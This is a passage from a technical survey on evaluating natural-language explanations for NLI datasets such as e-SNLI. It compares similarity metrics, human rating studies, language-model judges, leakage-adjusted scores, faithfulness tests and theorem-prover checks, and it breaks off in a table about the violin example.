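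The human explanations are the most accurate but have a lower BLEU score than two of the systems, probably because a trained network generates the most typical sentence for a pair, while each person writes in their own way. BLEU may therefore rank systems correctly only when they are similar, as these three were. They came from the same researchers and had similar designs and the same training data.

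BLEU stayed in use after this result. *WT5?!* (2020), which trained a large language model to output labels with explanations, used it for e-SNLI and CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for common-sense questions. The paper warns that many of CoS-E's references are nonsense. For the question of what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the reference explanation is "health complications". BLEU would give a good explanation of this answer a score of 0 and would give a high score only to an explanation that resembled the reference.

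### How well the scores track people's ratings

A better test is to have people rate many explanations and check whether a metric puts them in the same order. Researchers usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between an explanation's rank by the metric and its rank by the ratings, and there are $n$ explanations without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

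It is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of causes and effects, such as a house alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. Another 56 people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. Explanations with top ratings for both served as the references. BLEU's correlation with informativeness was 0.13 when it counted sequences of up to four words, as it usually does, and 0.31 when it counted only single words. BERTScore's correlation was 0.37 and BLEURT's was 0.39. All of these correlations were slightly lower for clarity.

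BLEU can score a good explanation below a bad one. People gave "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" the highest possible ratings, but its four-word BLEU score was 0 and its single-word score was 0.19. For another diagram, "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" had a single-word score of 0.28, although people rated it 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. BLEURT ranked the two correctly, with scores of 0.52 for the first and 0.30 for the second.

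Even these modest correlations may be too high. Clinciu and colleagues removed explanations with about as many good ratings as bad ones. This left at most 142, mostly ones that were clearly good or clearly bad, which are the easiest to rank. With so few explanations, BLEURT's lead over single-word BLEU could also be due to chance. The explanations were all human-written and weren't about NLI.

*e-ViL* is closer to e-SNLI and much larger. It collected ratings for 3,566 explanations by four models on three datasets. One dataset, e-SNLI-VE, replaces e-SNLI's premises, which are photo captions, with the photos themselves. Raters judged whether each explanation justified the answer. The table compares the correlations with those for translation.

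| Metric | Translation | Diagrams, informativeness | e-SNLI-VE | All three image datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.475 | 0.13 | 0.139 | 0.216 |
| BERTScore | 0.768 | 0.37 | 0.189 | 0.293 |
| BLEURT | 0.818 | 0.39 | 0.208 | 0.248 |

The translation figures use Pearson's correlation, a different measure, and BLEURT was trained on ratings from the same competition, so only the large differences between columns mean much. BERTScore's 0.293 was the highest correlation of any metric in *e-ViL* across all three datasets. Its square is 0.086, so BERTScore's ranking accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the ranking based on ratings.

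The results also varied between the datasets. On VQA-X, whose explanations are often as predictable as "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard", the best metric reached a correlation of 0.438. On VCR, where people speculate about what is happening in scenes from films, no metric exceeded 0.138, and BLEU's correlation wasn't significant. The metrics did best on predictable explanations, which are also the least informative.

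The figures for e-SNLI-VE might be somewhat better with text premises. Its references come from e-SNLI, so they mostly explain the caption rather than the photo. Raters gave about 17% of these references a "no" or "weak no", and similarity to a bad reference doesn't help predict a good rating.

Part of the problem is that a rating can cover different qualities. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with people's separate ratings of the grammar, sufficiency and conciseness of explanations for common-sense questions. Both metrics matched the grammar ratings well, but not the other two. Many explanations with low BLEU scores got good ratings. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) evaluated explanations of why a post is hateful, and again found that BLEURT and BERTScore matched human judgments better than BLEU did.

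### Seven models and 4,000 ratings per question

If a metric is good for ranking systems, a large gap between two systems' scores should at least show up in what people think of their explanations. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, tested this on e-SNLI. Their main interest was in whether a model explains better with extra knowledge, such as that snow goes with cold weather. They compared seven models:

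| Model | Label accuracy | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.20% | 19.71 | −0.820 |
| Base model with generated common-sense phrases | 88.97% | 18.84 | −0.822 |
| Base model with word links from a knowledge graph | 89.02% | 20.1 | −0.799 |
| Base model with both | 89.07% | 19.66 | −0.809 |
| GPT-2 | 89.70% | 26.90 | −0.577 |
| Filtered ensemble | 90.24% | 27.09 | −0.577 |
| WT5-11B | 92.3% | 29.01 | −0.511 |

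In the filtered ensemble, several models vote on the label, but a model's vote counts only if another model can recover the same label from its explanation. GPT-2 then writes an explanation for the winning label. WT5-11B is the largest model from *WT5?!*, which reports a BLEU score of 33.7 for the same explanations because it used a different BLEU program. The scores differ by nearly 5 points. Among the three 2018 systems, only the first and last differ by more, so a BLEU score means little unless researchers name the program.

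For the crowd study, two annotators judged how much outside knowledge 250 test pairs required, and agreed on 179. Schuff and colleagues took 50 pairs that needed little knowledge and 50 that needed a lot. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged the output of the seven models and e-SNLI's own labels and explanations. They answered four questions about each item: whether the label was correct, and whether the explanation was correct, was grammatical, and included the common-sense knowledge that the pair required. Five workers rated each item, so each question received 500 ratings per source and 4,000 in total.

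Some workers approve of nearly everything, and some pairs are easier than others. The analysis allowed for this with a mixed model, in which the chance of a "yes" depends on

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{source}} + \beta_{\text{knowledge}} + u_{\text{worker}} + v_{\text{pair}}$$

The $\beta$ terms are fixed effects for the explanation's source and how much knowledge the pair needed. The $u$ and $v$ terms adjust for each worker and each pair.

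WT5-11B and the model with common-sense phrases had the largest gap in BLEU, 10.17 points, but their human ratings did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. The reference explanations ranked in the lower half on all four, though not significantly below any model. Schuff and colleagues call this an "alarming disconnect" between automatic scores and human ratings, and suggest that e-SNLI may no longer distinguish between strong models.

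The study doesn't show that the models explained equally well, though. A non-significant difference can mean that two models are equal or that the study was too small or too noisy to separate them. The study compared 28 pairs of sources on each question, so the test for any one pair had to be strict. If workers approve of about three quarters of the explanations and their ratings are independent, a study of this size would usually detect a true difference of 11 percentage points, but would detect a difference of 5 points only about one time in ten.

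The ratings were also noisy. Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses because workers had finished in under five minutes. If the 4,000 ratings include these, only about 2,760 per question remained. The time limit doesn't exclude workers who answered carelessly but slowly, and careless answers make the differences between models look smaller.

The question about labels is a useful check on the workers. e-SNLI's own labels are correct by the dataset's standard, while the models' labels are wrong for 8–11% of the test set. Workers should therefore have approved of the dataset's labels most often, but they approved of them least often. They may have disagreed with many of SNLI's labels, or they may not have been reading closely. Either way, if the ratings didn't reflect this difference, they could also have failed to reflect real differences between explanations.

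The workers did rate the filtered ensemble's explanations correct significantly more often than those of the base model and of the base model with both kinds of knowledge. The ensemble scores about 7.4 BLEU points higher than each, so in these two cases the ratings agreed with BLEU. The study is good evidence that a large gap in BLEU doesn't guarantee a visible gap in quality, but much weaker evidence that BLEU is useless for ranking systems.

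### How to run a rating study

The metrics are so weak that anyone who needs to know whether free-text explanations are good has to ask people at some point. The design of that human evaluation matters, as two results for reference explanations show. In *e-ViL*, the references for e-SNLI-VE scored 76.2 out of 100 and the best model scored 68.9, whereas in the study by Schuff and colleagues the references had no advantage over the models' explanations. The two studies used different models and types of premise, but *e-ViL* also did more to make its raters think.

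*e-ViL* required raters to answer the question themselves before they saw any explanation. This made them consider the problem and let the researchers discard ratings from anyone who answered wrongly. But people can reasonably disagree about a label. When three *e-ViL* researchers labelled 100 pairs from e-SNLI-VE, all three agreed on only 54, so this filter probably removes some careful raters. A study of disagreement should keep their ratings and analyse them separately.

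*e-ViL*'s raters answered "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. They rated a model's explanation and the reference for the same pair without knowing which was which, and rated only one model at a time so that a bad model wouldn't make another look better. Raters also marked what was wrong with each explanation. For e-SNLI-VE, 28.7% of the models' explanations didn't justify the answer sufficiently, 21.3% were untrue to the image and 12.8% made no sense. These figures are more useful to a developer than an average rating because each flaw needs a different remedy.

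Researchers also have to decide what to do when the model's label is wrong. *e-ViL* had people rate explanations only for correct answers and multiplied the average rating by the model's accuracy. Its best model on e-SNLI-VE labelled 79.5% of the pairs correctly and had an average rating of 68.9, so its overall score was $0.795 \times 68.9 \approx 54.8$. Without the multiplication, a model could score well by answering only the easy pairs correctly and explaining those well.

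Researchers should include some explanations whose quality is already known, which none of these studies did apart from including the references. If raters accept "An instrument is a violin" as often as "A violin is an instrument", their ratings aren't evidence about logic. Researchers should also report how well the raters agreed. Clinciu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They got only 0.377 for informativeness and 0.319 for clarity, even after removing the contested explanations.

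To claim that two models are equally good, researchers need to choose in advance the largest difference they consider unimportant, and show that the confidence interval for the true difference lies entirely within that margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points and approval rates around 75%, this takes roughly 1,300 independent ratings per model, more than twice as many as in the study of the seven models. Several ratings of the same explanation aren't fully independent, so it is better to add pairs than raters.

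### Current use

Researchers still report these metrics, now often alongside judgments from a language model. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses BLEU and BLEURT to score generated text, and ChatGPT to check whether generated conclusions contradict their premises. A chapter of Sun's 2026 thesis, first published as a conference paper in 2025, reports BERTScore and SacreBLEU (a standardised BLEU program) for explanations of e-SNLI pairs.

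The evidence for the metrics hasn't become much more consistent. Oliva and colleagues reviewed how researchers had validated them and found that the studies used different tasks, correlation measures and standards of human judgment, so their results are hard to compare. Some conclusions contradict each other. Among versions of ROUGE, a relative of BLEU for scoring summaries, the single-word version agreed with people least in one study and most in another. Studies cited in the review repeatedly found that metrics are better at comparing whole systems than single texts, and better at spotting bad output than at telling good output from mediocre output.

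Both patterns make it harder to score explanations by current models, which are mostly fluent and on topic. Length is another problem. Model-written explanations of e-SNLI pairs are often several times as long as human ones. If a model writes 50 words and the reference has 11, at most 11 of the 50 can match, so the explanation can't score above 0.22 for single words even if it contains the whole reference. A terse model will score higher than one that explains more. BLEURT may have a similar weakness, since it was trained on ratings of translations from 2019 or earlier. Sellam and colleagues themselves warn that a metric trained on old ratings may fail to distinguish the best of the newer systems.

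The metrics are still useful while developing a system. Human ratings for every setting were too expensive, so *e-ViL* used a combination of BERTScore and four older metrics to choose between versions of each model, and collected human ratings only for the final versions. This is a reasonable compromise because versions of one model tend to produce explanations of similar style and length, which removes some of the differences that mislead the metrics.

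## Judging free text without a reference

Similarity metrics are weak and human ratings are expensive, so researchers also use checks that need neither. Some ask a language model to grade the explanation, and others measure how much the explanation helps a reader predict the label. To test whether the explanation reflects what led the evaluated model to its answer, researchers change the premise-hypothesis pair or the explanation and observe how that model's output changes.

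### Model judges

The simplest model judge receives the pair, the label, the explanation and a list of criteria, and returns a grade. Its grades can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, tried to reduce this dependence by asking the judge only ordinary NLI questions.

The explanations in their study have an unusual job. A model receives two sentences that seem to contradict each other and has to explain how both could be true. In one pair, the premise is that a single large clay pot cooked all of a group's food, and the hypothesis is that the group used multiple clay pots. GPT-5.6 Sol explained that the group's pot kept wearing out, so they used several over time. The judge checks such an explanation in three steps:

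1. It labels the original pair. The researchers keep the pair only if the label is contradiction.
2. It labels the pair again with the explanation added to the premise. The label must now be entailment.
3. It labels the premise and the explanation as a pair of their own. The label must not be contradiction.

If $J(a,b)$ is the judge's label for premise $a$ and hypothesis $b$, the explanation $e$ succeeds when

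$$J(p,h) = \text{contradiction}, \qquad J(p+e,\,h) = \text{entailment}, \qquad J(p,e) \ne \text{contradiction}$$

This resembles the test for logical validity but is looser, because the hypothesis only has to be "most likely true". Without the third step, a model could succeed by denying the premise, for example by writing that the group had owned several pots all along.

To choose a judge, Chan and colleagues used 1,599 MNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people. They tested 13 models on the pairs where at least 80 people agreed. Gemma 4 31B matched the majority label most often, at 94.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.4%. The published percentages imply that only 289 pairs had that much agreement, so the gap between the two models is six pairs. Gemma also came first on the full set, but with only 75%. That figure is more relevant because people disagreed about the 275 pairs available for the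 main experiment, which on average only 62% had called contradictions.

The researchers then tested the judge with decoys, which reuse words from the pair without resolving the contradiction. In one pair, the premise is that many Americans suspected Communists of infiltrating Washington, and the hypothesis is that Communists assisted the American government. In the decoy, "they" were eager to assist the government by reporting suspected Communists, so the helpers are the Communists' opponents. The judge accepted 2% of the decoys written by a model and 6% of those written by the researchers.

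It did worse on real explanations. Two of the researchers graded 104 of them and agreed with each other on 79. The precision and recall that they report for the judge on those 79 imply these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Both people accept | 12 | 5 |
| Both people reject | 9 | 53 |

The judge was right about 65 of the 79, or 82%, but a judge that rejected everything would have been right about 62, or 78%. The judge accepted 21 explanations, including nine that both people had rejected. It therefore accepted about 15% of the bad explanations, several times the rate for the model-written decoys. The decoys were probably easier to spot than models' unintended mistakes. Part of the difference may also come from the questions, since the people judged whether an explanation was plausible, while the judge only checked that it didn't contradict the premise.

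Cohen's kappa was 0.37 and 0.39 between the judge and each of the two annotators, and 0.43 between the annotators. By this measure the judge is almost as good as another annotator, but mainly because the annotators agreed poorly with each other. Replacing Gemma with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge barely changed the explaining models' success rates, so the results are less likely to depend on one model's quirks, though both judges could make the same mistakes.

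The procedure doesn't transfer directly to e-SNLI. For the violin pair, a competent judge would choose entailment before reading any explanation. Adding "Violins are made of wood" to the premise would leave the label unchanged, so this useless explanation would pass. The procedure works for reconciling contradictions because the explanation has to change the label.

Language-model judges can also do much worse. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compared three of them with a legal expert on 30 sets of passages from ten human rights cases. A second expert or one of two automatic methods had picked each set. The first expert decided whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish it. The judges' kappa with this expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, depending on the judge, the question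 and the prompt. Adding examples of the expert's decisions to the prompt raised Gemma 2's kappa for sufficiency from −0.03 to 0.20, but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.40 to 0.30.

With only 30 sets, none of these figures is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the best one runs from 0.05 to 0.71, so the apparent effects of the examples could be due to chance. The judges were also older than those in the contradiction study, and many of the automatically chosen passages were fragments such as "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". Namazov and colleagues didn't have a second expert grade the same sets, so it isn't clear how much agreement to expect. Their results are a good reason to test a judge on legal material before using it there, but they don't show that current models would fail.

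A judge can give the same grades each time it is run and still disagree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared this consistency with agreement with people. Nine people and two small judges scored 300 answers from a GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
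| Correlation with people's scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over people's scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was more consistent but agreed less with people. A judge can be consistent without being informative, for example by giving every answer a score of 70. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between two people was 0.967. That is very high for open-ended ratings, and suggests that people could easily tell which answers were bad.

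None of these studies had judges grade ordinary explanations of e-SNLI labels, so anyone who wants to use a judge for e-SNLI should first compare its grades with people's on such explanations. The test should include deliberate errors, as with human raters, and also failures from the models under evaluation. It should also report how many of the explanations accepted by the judge were rejected by people, because when most explanations are bad, a judge can have high overall accuracy even if many of the explanations it accepts are bad.

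### Usefulness and label leakage

If an explanation is useful, a reader should be able to predict the label better with it than without it. A simple way to measure this is to give a person or a model the premise and hypothesis along with the explanation, and see how often they get the label right. This test is vulnerable to label leakage, where the explanation gives away the label. For example, "The label is entailment" would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

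e-SNLI explanations seldom name the label, but stock phrases such as "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" usually give it away. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it got 96.83% of the test labels right. A similar network that received the premise and the hypothesis instead got 84%.

A good explanation can leak the label. "One cannot play the violin and sleep simultaneously" gives the label away and is a good reason for it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore tried to control for leakage instead of penalising it. They trained a language model, T5-Base, as a "simulator" that predicts which label the explaining model chose, even if that label is wrong. The simulator makes three predictions for each item: from the pair alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation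 counts as leaking if the simulator correctly predicts the model's label from the explanation alone.

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the simulator is right about item $i$ when it has both the pair and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the pair alone. If there are $n_1$ leaking explanations and $n_0$ others, the score is

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \text{ in group } k}(a_i - b_i) \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

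Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak, and the simulator does as follows:

| Explanations | Number | Right from the pair alone | Right with the explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | 0.20 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −0.10 |

Overall, the explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 78 to 95, a gain of 0.17. The leakage-adjusted score is only $(0.20 - 0.10)/2 = 0.05$, because half its weight goes to the explanations that don't leak, and those make the simulator slightly worse.

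Hase and colleagues applied the score to human explanations and to four systems built on T5. These are the results for e-SNLI, with LAS in percentage points and 95% confidence intervals:

| Source of the explanation | Simulator accuracy | BLEU | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | | 4.3 ± 2.0 |
| One explanation per label, then a choice of label | 99.8% | 20.9 | 6.7 ± 4.5 |
| Label, then an explanation of it | 100.0% | 19.4 | 4.3 ± 4.1 |
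| Explanation, then a label based on it and the pair | 93.9% | 20.0 | 0.6 ± 0.9 |
| Explanation and label produced separately | 93.7% | 19.5 | −15.8 ± 1.8 |

The BLEU scores are almost the same, but the last system scores lower than the rest on LAS. It writes its explanation without access to the label it has chosen, and its explanations that don't leak the label tend to mislead the simulator. The two systems that explain a given label do about as well as people on LAS, though the intervals are wide.

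The width is partly due to the definition. Hase and colleagues estimate that 97% of human e-SNLI explanations leak, so the other 3%, about 300 test explanations, determine half the score. Each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If every explanation leaked, $n_0$ would be zero and the score would be undefined, as *RORA* (2024) points out.

The simulator also makes many mistakes about which explanations leak. Three of the researchers tried to predict the label from the explanation alone for 600 items from e-SNLI and CoS-E. They recovered the label from 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classed as not leaking. The small group that determines half the score therefore contains many explanations that reveal the label to a human reader.

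LAS also can't detect a plausible but false account of what a model did. "A violin is an instrument" may help the simulator predict "entailment", and so raise the score, even if the model relied only on the word "instrument".

Hase and colleagues also trained some of their systems directly to write explanations that helped the simulator, with a penalty for leakage. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant. That change raised the score of the weakest system on e-SNLI from −15.8 to −10.1, so its explanations still made the simulator less accurate on average.

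Later scores compare the explanation with an empty one. In *REV* (2022), the empty explanation $B$ just combines the pair and the label, as in "A woman playing the violin implies that a woman is playing an instrument". The score for an explanation $R$ is the extra information it provides about the label $Y$:

$$\text{REV}(R) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R, B)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}$ measures how uncertain a model from a chosen family $\mathcal V$ is about the label. Suppose the model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 after reading $B$, and 0.95 after also reading the explanation "A violin is an instrument". The explanation contributes $\log_2(0.95/0.90) \approx 0.08$ bits. A paraphrase of $B$ would contribute about 0 bits, although it reveals the label just as clearly.

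However, $B$ also contains the label. The more easily the model can recover the label from $B$, the less a good explanation can add. *RORA* divides an explanation into a part that leaks the label and the remaining information, and aims to credit only the remaining information. In "One cannot play the violin and sleep simultaneously", the leaking part would be roughly "one cannot" and "simultaneously". But those words also make the sentence a reason for the label, since "play the violin" and "sleep" don't conflict on their own. Any score that removes leakage has to decide what counts as leakage, and for e-SNLI that will often include part of what makes an explanation good.

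Leakage affects human ratings as well. Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations from 1 to 5. On e-SNLI, explanations that gave the label away to the simulator averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. Leakage predicted the ratings better than anything else they measured, while LAS didn't correlate well with the ratings.

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) asked more directly whether the explanations people prefer are the useful ones. They trained one GPT-2 model only to write explanations and another to choose labels as well. They gave each input and its explanation to a BERT classifier and measured the classifier's accuracy. Three of the researchers judged 200 examples from e-SNLI and 200 from ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers.

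| | ECQA, explanations only | ECQA, explanations and labels | e-SNLI, explanations only | e-SNLI, explanations and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be valid reasoning | 28.5% | 10.7% | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| Judged factually correct | 44.3% | 33.3% | 75.5% | 81.3% |
| Classifier accuracy | 46.0% | 46.8% | 86.6% | 86.3% |

On ECQA, people clearly preferred the explanations from the first model, but the classifier did no better with them. Kunz and colleagues suggest that a false explanation can still contain a useful hint. In one question, an archaeologist sees artifacts he knows are fake, and the classifier has to reject "painful memories" as the answer to how he felt. The first model wrote a sensible explanation, "Painful memories is not a feeling". The second wrote a strange sentence about people who fear being embarrassed, but "embarrassed" is a clue to a better answer.

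The evidence for the paper's title comes almost entirely from this one comparison between two small models. On e-SNLI, the two models' explanations had nearly equal ratings and nearly equal accuracies, so the two measures don't conflict. More importantly, neither model's explanations helped on e-SNLI. The classifier got 89.8% of the labels right with no explanation and 99.3% with the human ones. Leakage may explain why the human explanations helped and the generated ones didn't. The human explanations reveal the correct label, while a generated explanation in the style of the wrong label pushes the classifier towards a mistake.

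### Tests of faithfulness

Camburu and colleagues used a hypothesis-only network to show that cue words help much less with writing explanations than with choosing labels. But a model that reads the whole pair can choose the label from cue words and still use the premise to write a good explanation, so a correct explanation doesn't rule out shortcuts. Most of the tests here date from 2019 to 2023 and used small models, so their results show what each test can detect but don't measure how faithful current models are.

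Designing a system so that its explanation causes its label may not guarantee that the explanation is faithful. In the explain-then-predict systems of Camburu and colleagues, one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone. *NILE* argues that the first network must already have selected a label in order to write an explanation for it. The second network may then predict the label from the explanation's form, such as "X implies Y", without using its content.

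*NILE* works differently. For each pair, it generates one explanation for every possible label. For the violin pair, they might be:

- **Entailment:** A violin is an instrument.
- **Neutral:** Not every violin is an instrument.
- **Contradiction:** One cannot play a violin and an instrument at the same time.

A second model reads the pair and these explanations, and picks the label whose explanation is most convincing. The model could still take a shortcut by recognising the first sentence as an entailment explanation from its form, and then deciding from the pair alone whether the label is entailment. To prevent this, the researchers added training examples in which a pair came with an explanation of the right form taken from another pair. For example, the violin pair might get "A dog is an animal", which the model had to score below "A violin is an instrument".

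One test of the system replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label. If the content of the explanations matters, accuracy should fall. Another test gave the system the explanations without the premise-hypothesis pairs.

| | Normal accuracy | Explanations shuffled | Explanations without the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mismatched training examples | 91.6–91.7% | 88.1–89.6% | 69.4–74.5% |
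| With mismatched training examples | 91.2–91.3% | 31.6–35.3% | 40.7–46.1% |

The ranges cover different versions of each system. The two kinds of system perform similarly with normal inputs. After shuffling, the first kind loses only a few points, so it made little use of the explanations' content, while the second kind falls to chance. The last column shows a common test of faithfulness, which checks whether the explanation alone is sufficient for the label. The first kind does better on this test, probably because it has learned to infer the label from the explanation's wording, so relying on the test would lead to the opposite conclusion about which kind makes more use of the explanations.

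The shuffling test is also limited, because the training examples taught the second kind of system to reject mismatched explanations, which is what the test measures. A model could learn to do this by checking whether the explanation mentions the same things as the pair, without following the reasoning. The researchers accept that other biases may remain, and argue that the advantage of their design is that one can test for them.

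When there is no separate explanation to swap, one can change the pair and look for conflicts between the explanations. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* automates this search for the better of the two explain-then-predict systems:

1. Train another network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis.
2. Turn one of the system's explanations into a conflicting statement, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
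3. Use the backwards network to find a hypothesis that might lead the system to produce the conflicting statement.
4. Give the system the original premise with the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation is one of the conflicting statements.

One premise describes a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that a guy is outside in the snow, the system predicted entailment and explained that "Snowboarding is done outside". When the hypothesis was "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside".

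The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct conflicts. The researchers checked 100 of them, and 82 involved a realistic hypothesis, which suggests about 443 realistic conflicts overall, or 4.5% of the test pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the search counted only explanations that matched a prepared statement word for word. The researchers also looked for conflicts by hand in three experiments and found none, so a few manual checks are not enough to show that a model is consistent.

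Contradictory explanations show that something is wrong, but not whether the model misreported at least one decision or accurately described a faulty one. For example, a model that answers questions about a photo might detect a dog when asked whether there is an animal, but miss it when asked whether there is a husky. The explanations "There is a dog" and "There is no dog" would both be faithful. Consistency doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model that chose labels from cue words could give the same sensible explanation for every sentence pair about violins and never contradict itself.

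A simpler test is to add noise to the input and check whether the label and the explanation become unreliable at the same rate. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023) object that this association is easy to achieve. A generator that receives the predicted label and writes whatever usually goes with it will change its explanation whenever the label changes, whether or not the explanation describes the reason for the label.

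They instead use the explanation to predict how the model should behave on a new hypothesis. A language model extracts the two things the explanation compares and uses them to rewrite the hypothesis. For the violin pair, the explanation links "violin" to "instrument", so the new hypothesis is "A woman is playing a violin". A model that relied on that link should still predict entailment, but one that relied on the word "instrument" might give a different answer because the word is no longer there.

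The expected label depends on the original one:

| Original label | What the explanation says | New hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is B | uses the premise's term | entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | uses the premise's term | entailment |
| Neutral | A doesn't imply B | uses the premise's term | entailment |
| Neutral | A doesn't imply B | keeps the hypothesis's term | neutral |

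In a neutral example, the hypothesis is that two kids walk home from school, and the explanation is "Kids walking down a sidewalk are not necessarily going home from school". The model should therefore predict entailment for "Two kids are walking down a sidewalk" and neutral for "Two kids are going home from school".

If $y'$ is the expected label and $\hat{y}'$ is the model's prediction for the new hypothesis, the score is

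$$\text{FTC} = 1 - d\big(p(\hat{y}'),\, p(y')\big)$$

In the simplest version, the distance $d$ is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't. Other versions compare probabilities, so a model that gives the right label a probability near 1 scores better than one that splits probability evenly between the labels.

Sia and colleagues tested the score on e-SNLI pairs with photos in place of the written premises. They had people write and label new hypotheses, and checked whether the score was higher when the model's prediction matched the human label. On this measure, 1 means the score separates matches from mismatches perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. One probability-based version reached 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the label, while LAS reached 0.41 to 0.59. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the new score, because the test closely resembles how that score is calculated.

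In a second, more independent experiment, the researchers made deliberately bad explanations by giving the generator only the premise, only the hypothesis or only the label. The average score fell from 0.13 for normal explanations to between −0.06 and −0.25. In one case LAS wrongly rose, from 0.047 for normal explanations to 0.068 for those based on the label alone.

The weak point is translating ordinary sentences into A and B. If the hypothesis is "the boy is outside" and the explanation is "A tire swing is usually installed outside", a naive substitution produces "the boy is a tire swing". A current language model would probably rewrite sentences better than the 2.7-billion-parameter model in the study, but *RORA* notes that free-text explanations for most tasks are too complex for this kind of logical analysis.

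The rules can give the wrong answer even when the rewriting is perfect. Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is playing an instrument", the label is contradiction and the explanation is again "A violin is an instrument". The new hypothesis would be "Nobody is playing a violin", which still contradicts the premise. The rule for contradictions treats entailment as the correct answer, so it would penalise a model for correctly answering "contradiction". The rules work only if every contradiction has an explanation of the form "A is not B", and this one doesn't.

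People also sometimes disagreed with the label that the rules had derived, usually because the human explanation was poor. Sia and colleagues left these cases out of their main comparison and got negative results when they included them. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation misrepresents the model, that the rewriting failed, or that the explanation was poor to begin with. Someone has to read the low-scoring examples to find out which.

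## Checking by formal proof whether the conclusion follows

People and language models fill gaps in an explanation from their own knowledge, and people often don't notice they are doing it. A theorem prover is a program that derives formulas from other formulas by fixed rules. It has no outside knowledge, so it can test strictly whether the hypothesis follows logically from the premise and the explanation alone. But the sentences have to be translated into formulas first, and errors in the translation can make the result wrong.

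### The violin example as a proof

The usual notation in this area is neo-Davidsonian event semantics, in which every action has its own variable, an agent and often a patient (whatever undergoes the action). With the smile and the background included, the premise about the violinist becomes

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{Woman}(x) \land \text{Smiling}(x) \land \text{Violin}(y) \land \text{Playing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,y)\\ &\land \text{Background}(z) \land \text{Turquoise}(z) \land \text{InFrontOf}(x,z)\end{aligned}$$

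and the hypothesis becomes

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists e\,\big(\text{Woman}(x) \land \text{Instrument}(y) \land \text{Playing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,y)\big)$$

The proof in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* runs as follows:

1. Premise: the first formula.
2. From 1, without the smile and the background: $\text{Woman}(x) \land \text{Violin}(y) \land \text{Playing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,y)$.
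3. Explanation: $\forall v\,(\text{Violin}(v) \to \text{Instrument}(v))$.
4. From 2 and 3: $\text{Woman}(x) \land \text{Instrument}(y) \land \text{Playing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,y)$.
5. From 4: such a woman, instrument and event exist, which is the hypothesis.

Line 2 is easy because in this notation every detail of the premise is a separate condition, joined to the rest by "and". If we drop any of these conditions, the rest is still true.

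To the prover, "Violin" and "Instrument" are labels with no more connection than "Violin" and "Turquoise". Without line 3 the proof fails, because the formulas allow a world where violins aren't instruments. The prover is equally indifferent to whether line 3 is true:

| Explanation | Does the hypothesis follow? | Is the explanation true? |
|---|---|---|
| A violin is an instrument | yes | yes |
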